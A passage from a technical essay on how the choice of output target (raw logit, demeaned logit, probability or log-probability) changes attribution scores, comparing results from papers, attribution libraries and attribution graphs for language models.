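A matters more to whether the model produces this exact response, but adding up token-level probability scores would put B first.

The probability of a long response is also inconveniently small. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. The log-probability is about −139, which the same format can represent.

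Summing log-probabilities also introduces a bias, because the total mostly reflects positions where the model was uncertain. A token's sensitivity is $1-p$, so a token with a probability of 0.2 counts 80 times as much as one with a probability of 0.99. The uncertain positions can include incidental choices of wording. If a response gives its answer twice, the second mention may be almost certain after the first, so it adds little. Researchers can limit this bias by scoring only the part of the response that interests them.

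### Defaults in attribution software

Two open-source libraries have different defaults. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, uses log-probability. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, users can choose probability instead for methods that remove or replace parts of the prompt, but gradient methods offer only log-probability. Captum's source code scores the whole response by adding up the token log-probabilities, and exponentiates the sum if the user has chosen probability. For a 200-token response like the one above, the resulting probability would be returned as zero before and after every ablation, so every part of the prompt would score zero. Captum generates at most 25 tokens unless the user changes the setting, so most responses are too short for this to happen.

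Inseq, a library for attributing generated text, attributes each generated token separately and uses its probability by default. Users can choose another function. Inseq's *Step Functions* lists log-probability as an option of the probability function, alongside functions for the logit and the entropy. The default works well for reading first-order scores one token at a time, but adding up the raw scores over a response attributes the sum of the token probabilities, which gives the result in the last row of the table above.

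### Targets in recent research

Recent papers that attribute whole responses mostly use log-probability. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the log-probability of a fixed response before and after replacing selected prompt tokens with an end-of-sequence token. It then divides the difference among the replaced tokens by working backwards through the model. At each operation, it uses the slope of the line between the operation's values in the two runs, rather than the slope at one point. The signed scores add up exactly to the difference, so they can be summed over a name, a sentence or a passage. The target can also be a chosen span of the response.

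By the same rule, treating the response's probability as the exponential of its log-probability would multiply every score by the same positive number, the change in probability divided by the change in log-probability. The ranking would therefore stay the same, unlike with integrated gradients. In one test on Qwen3-8B that deletes prompt tokens in order of rank, the method performed best on 10 of 13 tasks. This is evidence for the method but not for choosing log-probability as the target, because every version tested used log-probability.

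*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by dividing the probability of the response given the full prompt by the probability of the response without that token's information, then taking the logarithm. A score of 2.3 means the token made the response about ten times more likely.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses three versions of the target for different purposes. Its method is trained to use a model's attention weights to predict how removing parts of the text would affect a generated sentence.

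| Job | Target | Does taking logarithms matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the effect of removing the five top-scoring parts | Log-probability | Yes, because they average the falls over many sentences |
| Check predicted against actual effects of random removals | Probability, by rank correlation | No, because ranks stay the same |
| Train the method | Log-odds, by linear correlation | Yes, because linear correlation depends on spacing |

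They say they use log-odds because a quantity that can take any value suits linear correlation better than a probability does. A logarithmic scale also suits their method because it predicts the effect of removing several parts by adding up the parts' scores. If each part multiplies a sentence's probability by a fixed factor, the effects add up exactly in log-probability but not in probability. They also nearly add up in log-odds for a long sentence with a tiny probability, since its log-odds and log-probability are almost equal.

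The choice also matters for internal features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for the features behind unwanted behaviour in models at OpenAI. They sampled pairs of completions to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without. For each feature, they estimated to first order how much the loss on each completion would rise if they replaced the feature's activation with its average value. They then averaged the difference between the two estimates over all the pairs (35 in one study and 148 in another).

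The paper describes a feature as having a causal role if removing it would make the completion less probable, which it equates with raising the completion's loss. The two are equivalent for a single completion, but the method compares completions. If one has a log-probability of −40 and the other −60, switching from log-probability to probability would give the first about 485 million times the weight of the second. The difference between them would then reflect only the likelier completion, and the average over pairs would reflect only the likeliest completions in the set.

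Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the 100 features with the highest attribution by adding them to or removing them from a model's activations and grading the new completions. More of these changed the behaviour than of the 100 features whose activations differed most between a misbehaving model and a normal one. This result supports using attribution to choose features, but they didn't repeat the comparison with another output target.

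## Experiments that compared attributions before and after the softmax

Few researchers have run the same attribution twice, changing only the output target. Most of those who did worked on image classifiers, where the output is a class instead of a token and the attribution is usually a heatmap over the image. They call logits "pre-softmax scores" and probabilities "post-softmax scores".

### The argument from information gain

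Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue mainly for probabilities. They start from the training loss, which is $L = -\log p_y$ for a picture of class $y$. The loss measures the information gained by replacing the classifier's predicted distribution with the true one, so they judge an input or activation $x$ by its effect on $L$. Its derivative can be written in two ways:

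$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = -\frac{1}{p_y}\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial x} = -\sum_k (1_{k=y} - p_k)\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}$$

The first expression needs the gradient of one probability, while the second needs the gradients of all the logits. The gradient of $z_y$ alone therefore misses part of the effect.

Lerma and Lucas argue against the view that the logits are the real output and the probabilities just a convenient way to display them. If that were so, they reply, training would have to set targets for the logits. In practice, even loss functions that take logits as input apply a softmax before comparing the result with the target.

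They also describe two cases in which uniform shifts in the logits make the two kinds of score differ. Two training runs could produce networks with identical probabilities but very different logit gradients. An activation could also raise every logit at the same rate, as feature U does in the basketball example, so that its probability gradient is 0 while its logit gradient can be any size.

Both cases count against the raw logit but not against the demeaned logit. The same is true of their argument that integrated gradients must use probabilities. They want the method to be model-agnostic, and networks with identical outputs can have different raw logits, but their log-probabilities and demeaned logits must be the same.

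The information argument most directly supports using log-probability, since the loss is the negative log-probability. Lerma and Lucas recognise this and ran preliminary tests with log-probability gradients. With few exceptions, the heatmaps looked much like those from probabilities. In their published example, which uses the last pooling layer of VGG19, the two kinds of heatmap are almost indistinguishable for Grad-CAM and a variant that keeps only positive gradients, but they differ for RSI Grad-CAM.

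This fits the previous section's results. Grad-CAM takes its gradient at a single point, so switching from probability to log-probability only rescales the heatmap. RSI Grad-CAM combines gradients from a series of images between a baseline and the input image, so probability and log-probability can give different heatmaps, as they can with integrated gradients.

Lerma and Lucas published no numerical measure of which heatmaps were better. They recommend using logits with methods whose gradients vanish when the classifier is confident, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities with methods that average along a path.

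### A picture of a cat and a dog

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves a relation between Grad-CAM's two kinds of heatmap. (CAM stands for class activation mapping, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM.) Let $E_k(j)$ be the value at position $j$ in the heatmap for the logit of class $k$, before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. The heatmap for the probability of class $y$ is then

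$$E^{\text{prob}}_y(j) = p_y \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \big[E_y(j) - E_k(j)\big]$$

This is the probability formula from earlier sections, with positions in the picture instead of features. There, the attribution was $p_y \sum_k p_k\,[c(s,y) - c(s,k)]$, and the term for $k=y$ is zero. The derivation carries over because Grad-CAM averages gradients, multiplies them by activations and adds up the results. All these steps are linear in the gradients, so the softmax derivatives pass straight through. (One intermediate line of Cai's proof has the difference the wrong way round, but the final formula is correct.)

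Cai's example is a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, classified by the 18-layer network ResNet-18. Grad-CAM also highlights the dog when the target is the logit for "tiger cat", but not when the target is the probability.

As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the part of the picture showing the cat adds 6 to the logit for "tiger cat" and 1 to the logit for "boxer", while the part showing the dog adds 3 and 7 to the same logits, giving totals of 9 and 8. The other 998 classes have negligible probability, and neither animal affects their logits.

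| Target | Score of the cat's region | Score of the dog's region |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of "tiger cat" | 6 | 3 |
| Demeaned logit | 5.99 | 2.99 |
| Log-probability | 1.34 | −1.08 |
| Probability | 0.98 | −0.79 |

The dog shares some features with the cat, so it raises the logit for "tiger cat", but it raises the logit for "boxer" more. Overall, it makes "tiger cat" less likely, so its score for the probability is negative and Grad-CAM sets it to zero. Demeaning the logits doesn't help here, because "boxer" is only one of the thousand classes in the average. Similarly, a feature in a language model can have a large positive demeaned score for a token and still lower that token's probability by raising the logit of another likely token more.

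Cai also shows a probability heatmap failing on a picture of an axolotl, a kind of salamander. ResNet-18 identified the animal with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, but the logit heatmap highlighted it and the probability heatmap did not. Cai attributes this to vanishing gradients. But the factor that vanishes, $p_y(1-p_y)$, is the same at every position, so in exact arithmetic scaling the map for display would cancel it. The failure is therefore numerical, since a probability this high rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Using log-odds as the target would avoid it.

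Cai's remedy is a target called ReST, the sum of the logit and the log-probability. The logit still contributes to the attribution when the log-probability saturates. In the cat-and-dog example, ReST gives the cat's region 7.34 and the dog's region 1.92, so the dog is fainter but still visible. Because ReST contains a raw logit, a uniform shift in the logits can still change the heatmap. Replacing the raw logit with the demeaned logit would avoid this.

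Cai compared the three targets on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 to explain the class that the network predicted.

| Measure | Logit | Probability | ReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in confidence when the network sees only the highlighted parts (lower is better) | 30.20% | 32.55% | 18.73% |
| Images whose confidence rises when it sees only those parts (higher is better) | 23.72% | 21.41% | 33.77% |
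| Average fall in confidence when it sees everything else (higher is better) | 42.20% | 38.89% | 51.89% |
| Overall size of the heatmap (lower is better) | 27.58 | 28.87 | 38.84 |

The ReST column uses the Grad-CAM results from Cai's main comparison because the ReST row in the experiment that compares targets seems to be a copying error. That row is identical to the main results for ShapleyCAM, Cai's new method. The two sets of figures differ by at most 0.16, so this doesn't affect the conclusion.

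ReST's advantage may come partly from the size of its heatmaps, which are about 41% larger than the logit heatmaps. Larger heatmaps keep more of the picture in the first two tests and remove more in the third, which would improve the scores even if the extra area were badly chosen. Cai warns that a heatmap covering nearly the whole picture can get almost perfect scores on some of these measures. On a combined measure that penalises size, the logit scored highest with 77.80, followed by ReST with 77.10 and probability with 76.38.

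The comparison between logits and probabilities is more informative, because their heatmaps are similar in size. The logit did slightly better on all three confidence measures in the table, although all three use the class probability. Eriksson and colleagues point out that such measures seem bound to favour explanations computed from the probability. One possible reason for the logit's advantage is that the gradient approximates the effect of small changes, while hiding much of a picture is a large change. Numerical failures on very confident predictions, such as the one for the axolotl, could also contribute.

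### Testing with planted causes

These measures are indirect because nobody knows which pixels caused a prediction. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) create a known cause by adding a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some training pictures and relabeling those pictures as one chosen class. The trained network then assigns almost any picture with the trigger to that class.

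The control worked well. With a half-transparent trigger, the altered networks assigned 99.8–100% of triggered pictures to the chosen class, compared with at most 0.8% for networks trained normally. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

An attribution method then ranks the pixels of a triggered picture by their importance to the chosen class. The researchers replace the top-ranked pixels with those from the clean version. They record how often the network still predicts the chosen class and what share of the trigger's pixels the method found. Restoring pixels instead of blacking them out avoids giving the network pictures with unnatural holes.

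They tested nine methods on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), a set of German traffic signs (43 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), using both logits and probabilities. Their findings are almost the opposite of Lerma and Lucas's advice.

| Methods | Lerma and Lucas's advice | Result with planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and a related method | Logits | Probabilities usually did better |
| Integrated gradients and three variants | Probabilities | Logits did better |
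| Gradients of individual pixels | Not discussed separately | Mixed, though logits found more of the trigger |

Yang and colleagues suggest that probabilities help the CAM methods because they carry information that distinguishes the classes, and that logits help the other methods because they preserve the activations for one class without normalising them. The formulas suggest more specific reasons.

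A triggered picture still shows its original object, so it resembles the photograph of the cat and the dog. The object's true class is likely the strongest competitor to the planted class, and a probability heatmap subtracts that competitor's map. This should help Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps easily mix up the object and the trigger. Saturation should do Grad-CAM little harm because it scales every position by the same factor, which doesn't change their order. For pixel gradients, the researchers ranked pixels by gradient size and ignored the sign. Subtracting the competing classes' gradients can then raise or lower a pixel's rank, so a mixed result is unsurprising.

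For integrated gradients, the likely problem is that, as described earlier, a few steps can barely cover the short stretch where the probability rises. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the margin between the planted class and its rivals rises steadily from −10 to 10, and the method takes five gradients at margins of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. If the logit gradients are equally large throughout, the middle gradient supplies 87% of the probability score but only 20% of the logit score, so any noise in it goes almost directly into the probability heatmap. Two of the variants in the benchmark used only five points per path, although they averaged over ten paths. More points might therefore narrow the gap, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

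The results show that no single target is best for every method, even when the correct answer is known. They don't refute Lerma and Lucas's reasoning about consistency between equivalent networks, because a logit heatmap can find a trigger in one network even if an equivalent network would give a different map.

Some details make the benchmark's results less reliable. The main text says that the later experiments used probabilities for the CAM methods and logits for the rest, but according to the appendix, the integration methods used probabilities and the example heatmaps used logits for the CAM methods. Yang and colleagues also tried Wang and Wang's contrastive output and report that it did worse than the probability for CAM methods other than FullGrad. If this was the weighted contrast, Grad-CAM should have ranked the pixels identically for both targets, because their gradients differ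 only by a positive factor. Yang and colleagues either used another version of the contrast or had a numerical error.

### Language models

The closest language-model counterpart is an experiment in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026). It changed only the target, keeping the sampled token fixed, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

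| Targets compared | Rank correlation | Overlap among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The first two rows fit the theory, since the logit is the only one of the three targets that doesn't depend on rival tokens' logits. The third row is surprising. The paper attributes the disagreement to the fact that the probability's gradient is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by the token's own probability. But this rescaling doesn't change the order of the attributions, so a method that uses a single gradient should give a correlation of 1. The disagreement must come from something else, such as averaging over several inputs, randomness in the method or rounding. Until the cause is clear, the figures are weak evidence about how much the target itself matters.

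*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares methods that work on different scales. Its test of word-level attributions used 100 examples and Tev1-0.8B, a small decision model. KernelSHAP and LIME remove random groups of words and fit word scores to the resulting probabilities, while S1-SHAP fits them to log-odds. On one version of a task about whether one sentence follows from another, removing S1-SHAP's top words caused the largest falls in both probability (0.664) and log-odds (4.927). On another version, where the model's confidence was only 0.5 to 0.85, the two probability methods lowered the probability slightly more, by 0.563 to 0.569.

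So the scale that suits a method may depend on how confident the model is.

The best evidence for units inside a language model comes from an older paper, *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023), which scored neurons in Llama-7B by how much they increased the probability or log-probability of the predicted word. Scoring by probability favoured neurons in the deepest layers, while scoring by log-probability also picked out neurons in somewhat earlier layers. To find out why, the researchers tracked the word through successive segments of the computation, numbered 0 to 60. Its log-probability rose roughly in a straight line over the first 40 segments, while its probability did so over the last 20.

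This reordering can occur even for one word on one prompt, because the word's probability before each neuron's output is added can differ. *NEAT* (2025), which uses this kind of score as a baseline, defines it as the word's probability with the neuron's output added to the running state, minus its probability without it. An early neuron might raise the probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, and a later one from 0.3 to 0.6 (invented numbers). The early neuron adds more to the log-probability (2.30 versus 0.69) but less to the probability (0.0009 versus 0.3). The 2023 paper adopted log-probability because it gave the best results in its experiments.

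*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which the choice of target also affected the results of activation patching. The researchers restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, while the model recalled facts. The effects were more concentrated on the last token of the fact's subject when measured by probability than by logit difference. When the researchers had replaced the subject, the ratio used to quantify this concentration was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. When they had added noise to the subject instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. A logit difference also depends on the logit of a second, chosen token, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax.

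Recent papers often choose an attribution target without testing the alternatives. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits and leaves probabilities to future work. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares several attribution methods on 300 sentences, using the demeaned logit as the target for all of them. One of these methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the target into credits that sum to it exactly. GPT-2's raw logit for the predicted token is around −100, so credits for the raw logit would mostly reflect an arbitrary offset. The raw and demeaned targets can therefore differ far more in GPT-2 than in the Qwen model discussed earlier, whose mean logit was a few units from zero.

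None of these experiments changes the output target of an attribution graph while holding the rest of the graph fixed. Such a comparison would need the same model, features, prompts and pruning rule for each target, followed by ablations to test whether the features that gained or lost rank affect the model's output. Training a language model to produce a certain token after a trigger phrase would provide a known cause in the prompt, but it wouldn't show which internal features carry the effect.

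### From a thousand classes to a vocabulary

The algebra holds for any number of outputs. Cai's theorem applies to tokens as well as classes, a uniform shift still cancels in the softmax, and a single gradient gives the same ranking for probability and log-probability. The plain average also behaves much the same, since one strong rival has almost no weight in it with either 1,000 or 131,072 outputs.

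Saturation depends on the number of outputs. Suppose the correct output's logit is 12 higher than the others, which are all equal.

| Number of outputs | Probability of the correct one | Sensitivity of its log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99994 | 0.00006 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 131,072 | 0.554 | 0.446 |

The same margin that makes a classifier nearly certain leaves the language model close to even odds, because the small probabilities of its many other tokens add up. To be as confident as the classifier with 1,000 classes, the language model would need a margin larger by about 4.9. Real logits are not equal in this way, and language models do become nearly certain of some tokens, but one can infer little about saturation in a language model from a given margin in an image classifier.

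Yang and colleagues found that the gap between logit and probability attributions narrowed as the number of classes grew, which they explain by the softmax spreading probability more evenly. Extending this trend to a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would be risky, because their three datasets also differ in image size and content, and because a softmax over many outputs can still put nearly all the probability on a few. In that case, the weighted average still amounts to a comparison with those few outputs. In the cat-and-dog example, adding 130,000 classes with negligible probability would leave the probability scores at 0.98 and −0.79 and the logit scores at 6 and 3.

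The benchmark's ranking of methods applies even less well to language models. Its integration methods follow a path from a reference image through every layer of the network. In a language model, a feature's direct contribution to a logit is linear once the normalisation is fixed, so the way a method samples the path doesn't affect the logit score, though it can still affect the score for the probability.

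## Why attribution graphs subtract the mean logit

An attribution graph traces a prediction back through many layers of features. The choice of output target sets the weights of the last edges, which changes the apparent importance of features many layers earlier that never write to the logits directly. The usual target is the demeaned logit. It is linear in the final state, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it, but it weights all rival tokens equally, however implausible they are.

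### From a prompt to a graph

MLP blocks are hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to replace them. Each of its features reads the running state at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The training loss penalises differences between the reconstructed and real outputs, as well as having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token.

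Substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. On its own, this model is too inaccurate to explain a particular prediction, since its top token matches the original model's on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, add the transcoder's errors back as constants, and freeze every attention pattern (how much each position draws on the others) and normalisation denominator at its value from that run. The local model then gives exactly the original logits on that prompt.

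With these parts frozen, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's activation function, so the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. But freezing them also means the graph can't show why an attention head attends to particular tokens. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

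The graph has a node for each active feature, each prompt token's embedding and each reconstruction error. It also has output nodes for the most likely next tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten nodes. In the basketball example, "basketball" has a probability of 0.875, which is below 95%, so "football" would get an output node too. Ameisen and colleagues call the 95% threshold arbitrary and say that fewer than three tokens are usually enough to reach it in the cases they study. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters and chooses output tokens by the same rule.

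The edges come from backward passes, one for each feature or output node that receives edges. Each such node $t$ has an input vector, which is the direction it reads from the running state. The software propagates this vector back through the frozen attention heads and the connections that carry the running state between layers, but stops gradients at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. This gives a vector $g_t^{\ell}$ at each earlier layer $\ell$ and position. If feature $s$ writes the direction $d_s^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, the edge from $s$ to $t$ is

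$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} d_s^{\ell}\cdot g_t^{\ell}$$

with each $g_t^{\ell}$ taken at the position of $s$. A single pass gives all the edges into $t$, however many sources there are.

For a feature node, the input vector is the feature's encoder direction. For the output node of token $y$, it is the gradient of the demeaned logit with respect to the final state:

$$v_y = \frac{\gamma \odot (u_y - \bar u)}{\rho}$$

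where $\bar u$ is the average unembedding vector. Subtracting the mean logit therefore only requires subtracting one vector before the backward pass. If a feature at the last position writes straight to the final state, its edge is $c(s,y) - \frac{1}{V}\sum_k c(s,k)$, the same demeaned attribution as in earlier sections. Features at earlier positions can also have edges to the output, because the frozen attention heads carry their directions forward. Apart from any bias terms, the edges into an output node sum to the token's demeaned logit.

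### Linearity and uniform shifts

Ameisen and colleagues want linear edges because they want to reason precisely about mechanisms, and they regard even the most principled ways of assigning credit in a nonlinear system as "somewhat fraught". They acknowledge that linear edges move the difficulty elsewhere. Some of it becomes paths with several steps, which a reader can follow, and some goes into the frozen attention patterns. Some may be hidden in shortcuts that exist in the transcoder but not in the original model.

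For the output, this reasoning rules out the log-probability, because its log-sum-exp term is not linear in the final state. It doesn't rule out the raw logit, so subtracting the mean needs a further, mathematical justification.

With the normalisation frozen, any weighted sum of logits $\sum_k w_k z_k$ with fixed coefficients is linear in the final state, and it ignores uniform shifts only if the coefficients sum to zero. Many targets pass both tests, including every logit difference. But suppose a researcher has no particular rival in mind and wants to treat all tokens other than $y$ alike. The other $V-1$ coefficients must then be equal, and for the total to be zero each must be $-w_y/(V-1)$. The result is

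$$w_y\Big(z_y - \frac{1}{V-1}\sum_{k\neq y} z_k\Big) = \frac{w_y V}{V-1}\Big(z_y - \frac{1}{V}\sum_k z_k\Big)$$

which is a multiple of the demeaned logit. Apart from its scale, the demeaned logit is the only linear target that ignores uniform shifts and treats all the other tokens alike.

In a graph with several output nodes, the difference between a feature's edges to two of them is its contribution to the difference between their logits. In the basketball example, feature D ("Jordan, so basketball") has an edge of 0.8 to basketball and −0.2 to football, so it contributes 1 to the difference between the two sports. Feature C ("say a sport") has an edge of 3 to each, so it contributes 0. Subtracting the mean logit doesn't change these differences, because it removes the same average contribution from both edges.

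### Pruning and the return of probabilities

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune most of it before anyone looks at it. The pruning uses the probabilities, which the demeaned logit does not include.

They first replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, with one row for each receiving node. A path's strength is the product of the edges along it. Adding up the paths of every length gives

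$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

A node's influence is its average entry in the output rows of $B$, weighted by the probabilities of the output tokens. The default settings keep the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence, then keep the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. They report that pruning typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

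The table applies this to the four features in the basketball example, with basketball as the only output node and nothing upstream of the features.

| Target | U | C | D | S | Smallest set holding at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 50% | 42% | 8% | 0% | U and C |
| Demeaned logit | 0% | 75% | 20% | 5% | C and D |
| Log-probability gradient | 0% | 12% | 45% | 43% | D and S |

Each target leaves a different pair of features in the graph. (The published pseudocode stops just before the threshold, so it would keep only the top feature in each row. In a graph with thousands of nodes, this makes a difference of one node.)

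Giving football its own output node changes the demeaned shares only slightly. Football's edges are 3 from C, −0.2 from D and −0.8 from S. Weighting the two rows of shares by 0.875 and 0.118 gives 75% to C, 18% to D and 7% to S. S's share rises because S lowers football's logit, and taking absolute values counts this as influence on football. A pruned graph can therefore contain features that made an output token less likely. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero, which would remove S's influence through football's node.

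The choice of target also changes the influence of features further back. Suppose a feature on the word "sport" supplies all of C's input, and a feature on "Jordan" supplies all the input to D and S. The edges between these features are the same for every target. But with the demeaned logit, the "sport" feature has 75% of the influence on basketball and the "Jordan" feature has 25%, while with the log-probability gradient they have 12% and 88%. For long prompts, software can start at the output nodes and compute edges only for the features that seem most influential so far, so the target also affects which parts of the graph are computed.

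Dividing each row by its total cancels any factor shared by all the edges into an output node. The gradients of a token's probability and log-probability differ only by the factor $p_y$, so they give identical influence shares. Both gradients also shrink overall as the model approaches certainty, and this shrinkage cancels too, unless rounding has already turned the gradients to zero. But a saturated feature like C still gets a low share, because its score is small relative to the others.

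Taking absolute values makes uniform shifts more harmful. If another feature subtracted 6 from every logit, it would exactly cancel U. Yet in a raw-logit graph, the two would account for 12/18 (67%) of the influence and push the useful features towards the pruning threshold. With the demeaned logit, both would have edges of zero.

Ameisen and colleagues also measure how much is lost through pruning. Their completeness score estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from visible parts of the graph rather than from reconstruction errors or pruned nodes. The results for one acronym prompt were as follows.

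| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

The score can't show whether the target was a good choice, because it measures each node's importance with the same influence values. A raw-logit graph could score well even if half its influence came from a feature like U.

### The Michael Jordan graph

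The graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and leads through features for sport and "say a sport", which raise the logits for basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and leads through basketball features, which raise the basketball logit and lower the football logit. Both groups of starting features also have direct edges to the basketball logit that pass only through attention heads.

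This is a summary drawn by hand. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features with similar roles into "supernodes", but the features in a group can be quite varied. One feature in the Michael Jordan group activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name.

To test the summary, they ablated groups of features in the original model. Ablating either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the basketball logit and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the two groups lie on parallel paths. Suppressing the intermediate group for discussions of basketball also had a large effect.

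The demeaned logit suits this graph because it keeps the sport path prominent. The log-probability gradient could make that path look minor, even though ablating its features has a large effect. The model gives basketball a probability of 65%. Suppose, for illustration, that other sports have 30% and everything else has 5%. With the log-probability gradient, a feature that adds 5 to every sport's logit would score 0.25, while a feature that adds 1 to basketball's logit alone would score 0.35. With demeaned logits in a large vocabulary, the scores would be close to 5 and 1.

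### Checking influence against ablation

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered output distributions. They compared these effects with three predictors: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the logit, and its influence through all paths. Influence correlated best with the ablation effects, followed by the direct edge and then the activation.

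The test is useful because KL divergence depends only on probabilities. Ablating a feature that only shifts all the logits by the same amount gives a divergence of zero, so a graph that ranks such features highly does badly on the test. In the basketball example, the divergence after ablation is 0.640 for C, 0.070 for D, 0.067 for S and 0 for U. The demeaned scores have the same order, while the raw logit puts U first and the log-probability gradient puts C third.

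The 20-prompt test supports counting indirect paths. But all its graphs used the same target, so it doesn't show that demeaned logits predict ablations better than another target would. A second test, also on 20 prompts, found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the measured effect of ablating the first. That result doesn't depend on the output target, because it concerns only the edges between features.

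For their larger evaluations, Ameisen and colleagues used 260 short passages whose next token the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" tokens. Below 80%, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the correct token's logit is more than 0.2. The filter therefore removes the predictions where saturation is worst, so the strongest argument for using logits doesn't apply to these evaluations. The case studies have no such limit. In one of them, the model gave "DAG" a probability of 99.2%.

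### A feature that suppresses implausible words

Subtracting the plain average can also give a feature that only lowers unrelated words a higher score than one that identifies the right sport. Suppose the basketball example had a fifth feature, J, that lowers the logit of each of the three unrelated words by 2 and leaves the sports unchanged, so the logits become 12, 10, 4, 4 and 4. J's average contribution is −6/5, so its demeaned score for basketball is 1.2, while D, which identifies the right sport, still scores 0.8.

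| Removed | Demeaned score | Share of demeaned influence | Share with log-probability gradient | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 58% | 2% | 0.123 |
| J | 1.2 | 23% | 1% | 0.006 |
| D | 0.8 | 15% | 49% | 0.187 |
| S | 0.2 | 4% | 49% | 0.186 |
| C and J together | 4.2 | 81% | 3% | 0.678 |

Removing J barely lowers the log-probability, while removing D lowers it about 33 times as much. But C and J together account for just over 80% of the demeaned influence, so a graph that kept the smallest set accounting for more than 80% would drop D. The graph would show that the model was going to name a sport, but not how it chose the right one.

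J's demeaned score correctly measures what J contributes to basketball's lead over the average token, but it is a poor guide to what happens when J alone is removed. Lowering every word except the two sports by 2 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising both sports by 2, so J is a weaker version of C. Removing J has little effect because C already suppresses the unrelated words. If C is absent, removing J lowers the log-probability by 0.555. The log-probability gradient correctly indicates that removing J alone has little effect, but it understates the effect of removing both. It gives C and J only 3% of the influence, although removing both has by far the largest effect in the table.

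Some features could have high demeaned scores without being useful even in this way. Suppose that on an English prompt, a feature subtracts 2 from the logits of half the tokens in a vocabulary of 131,072. These tokens are all in other alphabets and have a combined probability of one in a million. The feature's average contribution is −1, so it scores 1 for every English token, about the same as D would in a vocabulary of that size. Removing it would lower the log-probability of the prediction by about 0.000006.

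We don't know how often this happens. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that clearly promotes "15" but also raises the logits of unrelated words such as "duty" and "gag". They believe these connections are irrelevant to the model's behaviour, since "duty" is very unlikely to be a plausible continuation when the feature is active. Such stray effects mostly cancel in a plain average over a large vocabulary, so they change the demeaned score substantially only when a feature moves much of the vocabulary in the same direction.

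### Choosing another target

Researchers can replace the plain average if it is unsuitable. Hanna and colleagues designed their library to accept any function of the logits, including the difference between two tokens' logits. The documentation for version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer*, published from a fork of the library, lists "specific logits or directions" as possible targets.

Using basketball's logit minus football's as the target gives D and S half the influence each and removes U, C and J. This suits the question of how the model picks between the two sports. The average of the two sports' logits minus the mean logit over the vocabulary can isolate the earlier step, in which the model narrows its choice to a sport. With this second target, in the original four-feature example, C scores 3, D scores 0.3, S scores −0.3 and U scores 0. One graph for each target would separate the two steps,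 which the ordinary graph for "basketball" combines.

The log-probability gradient can also serve as a fixed direction. Compute the probabilities on the prompt, then freeze them in the same way as the attention patterns. The input vector becomes

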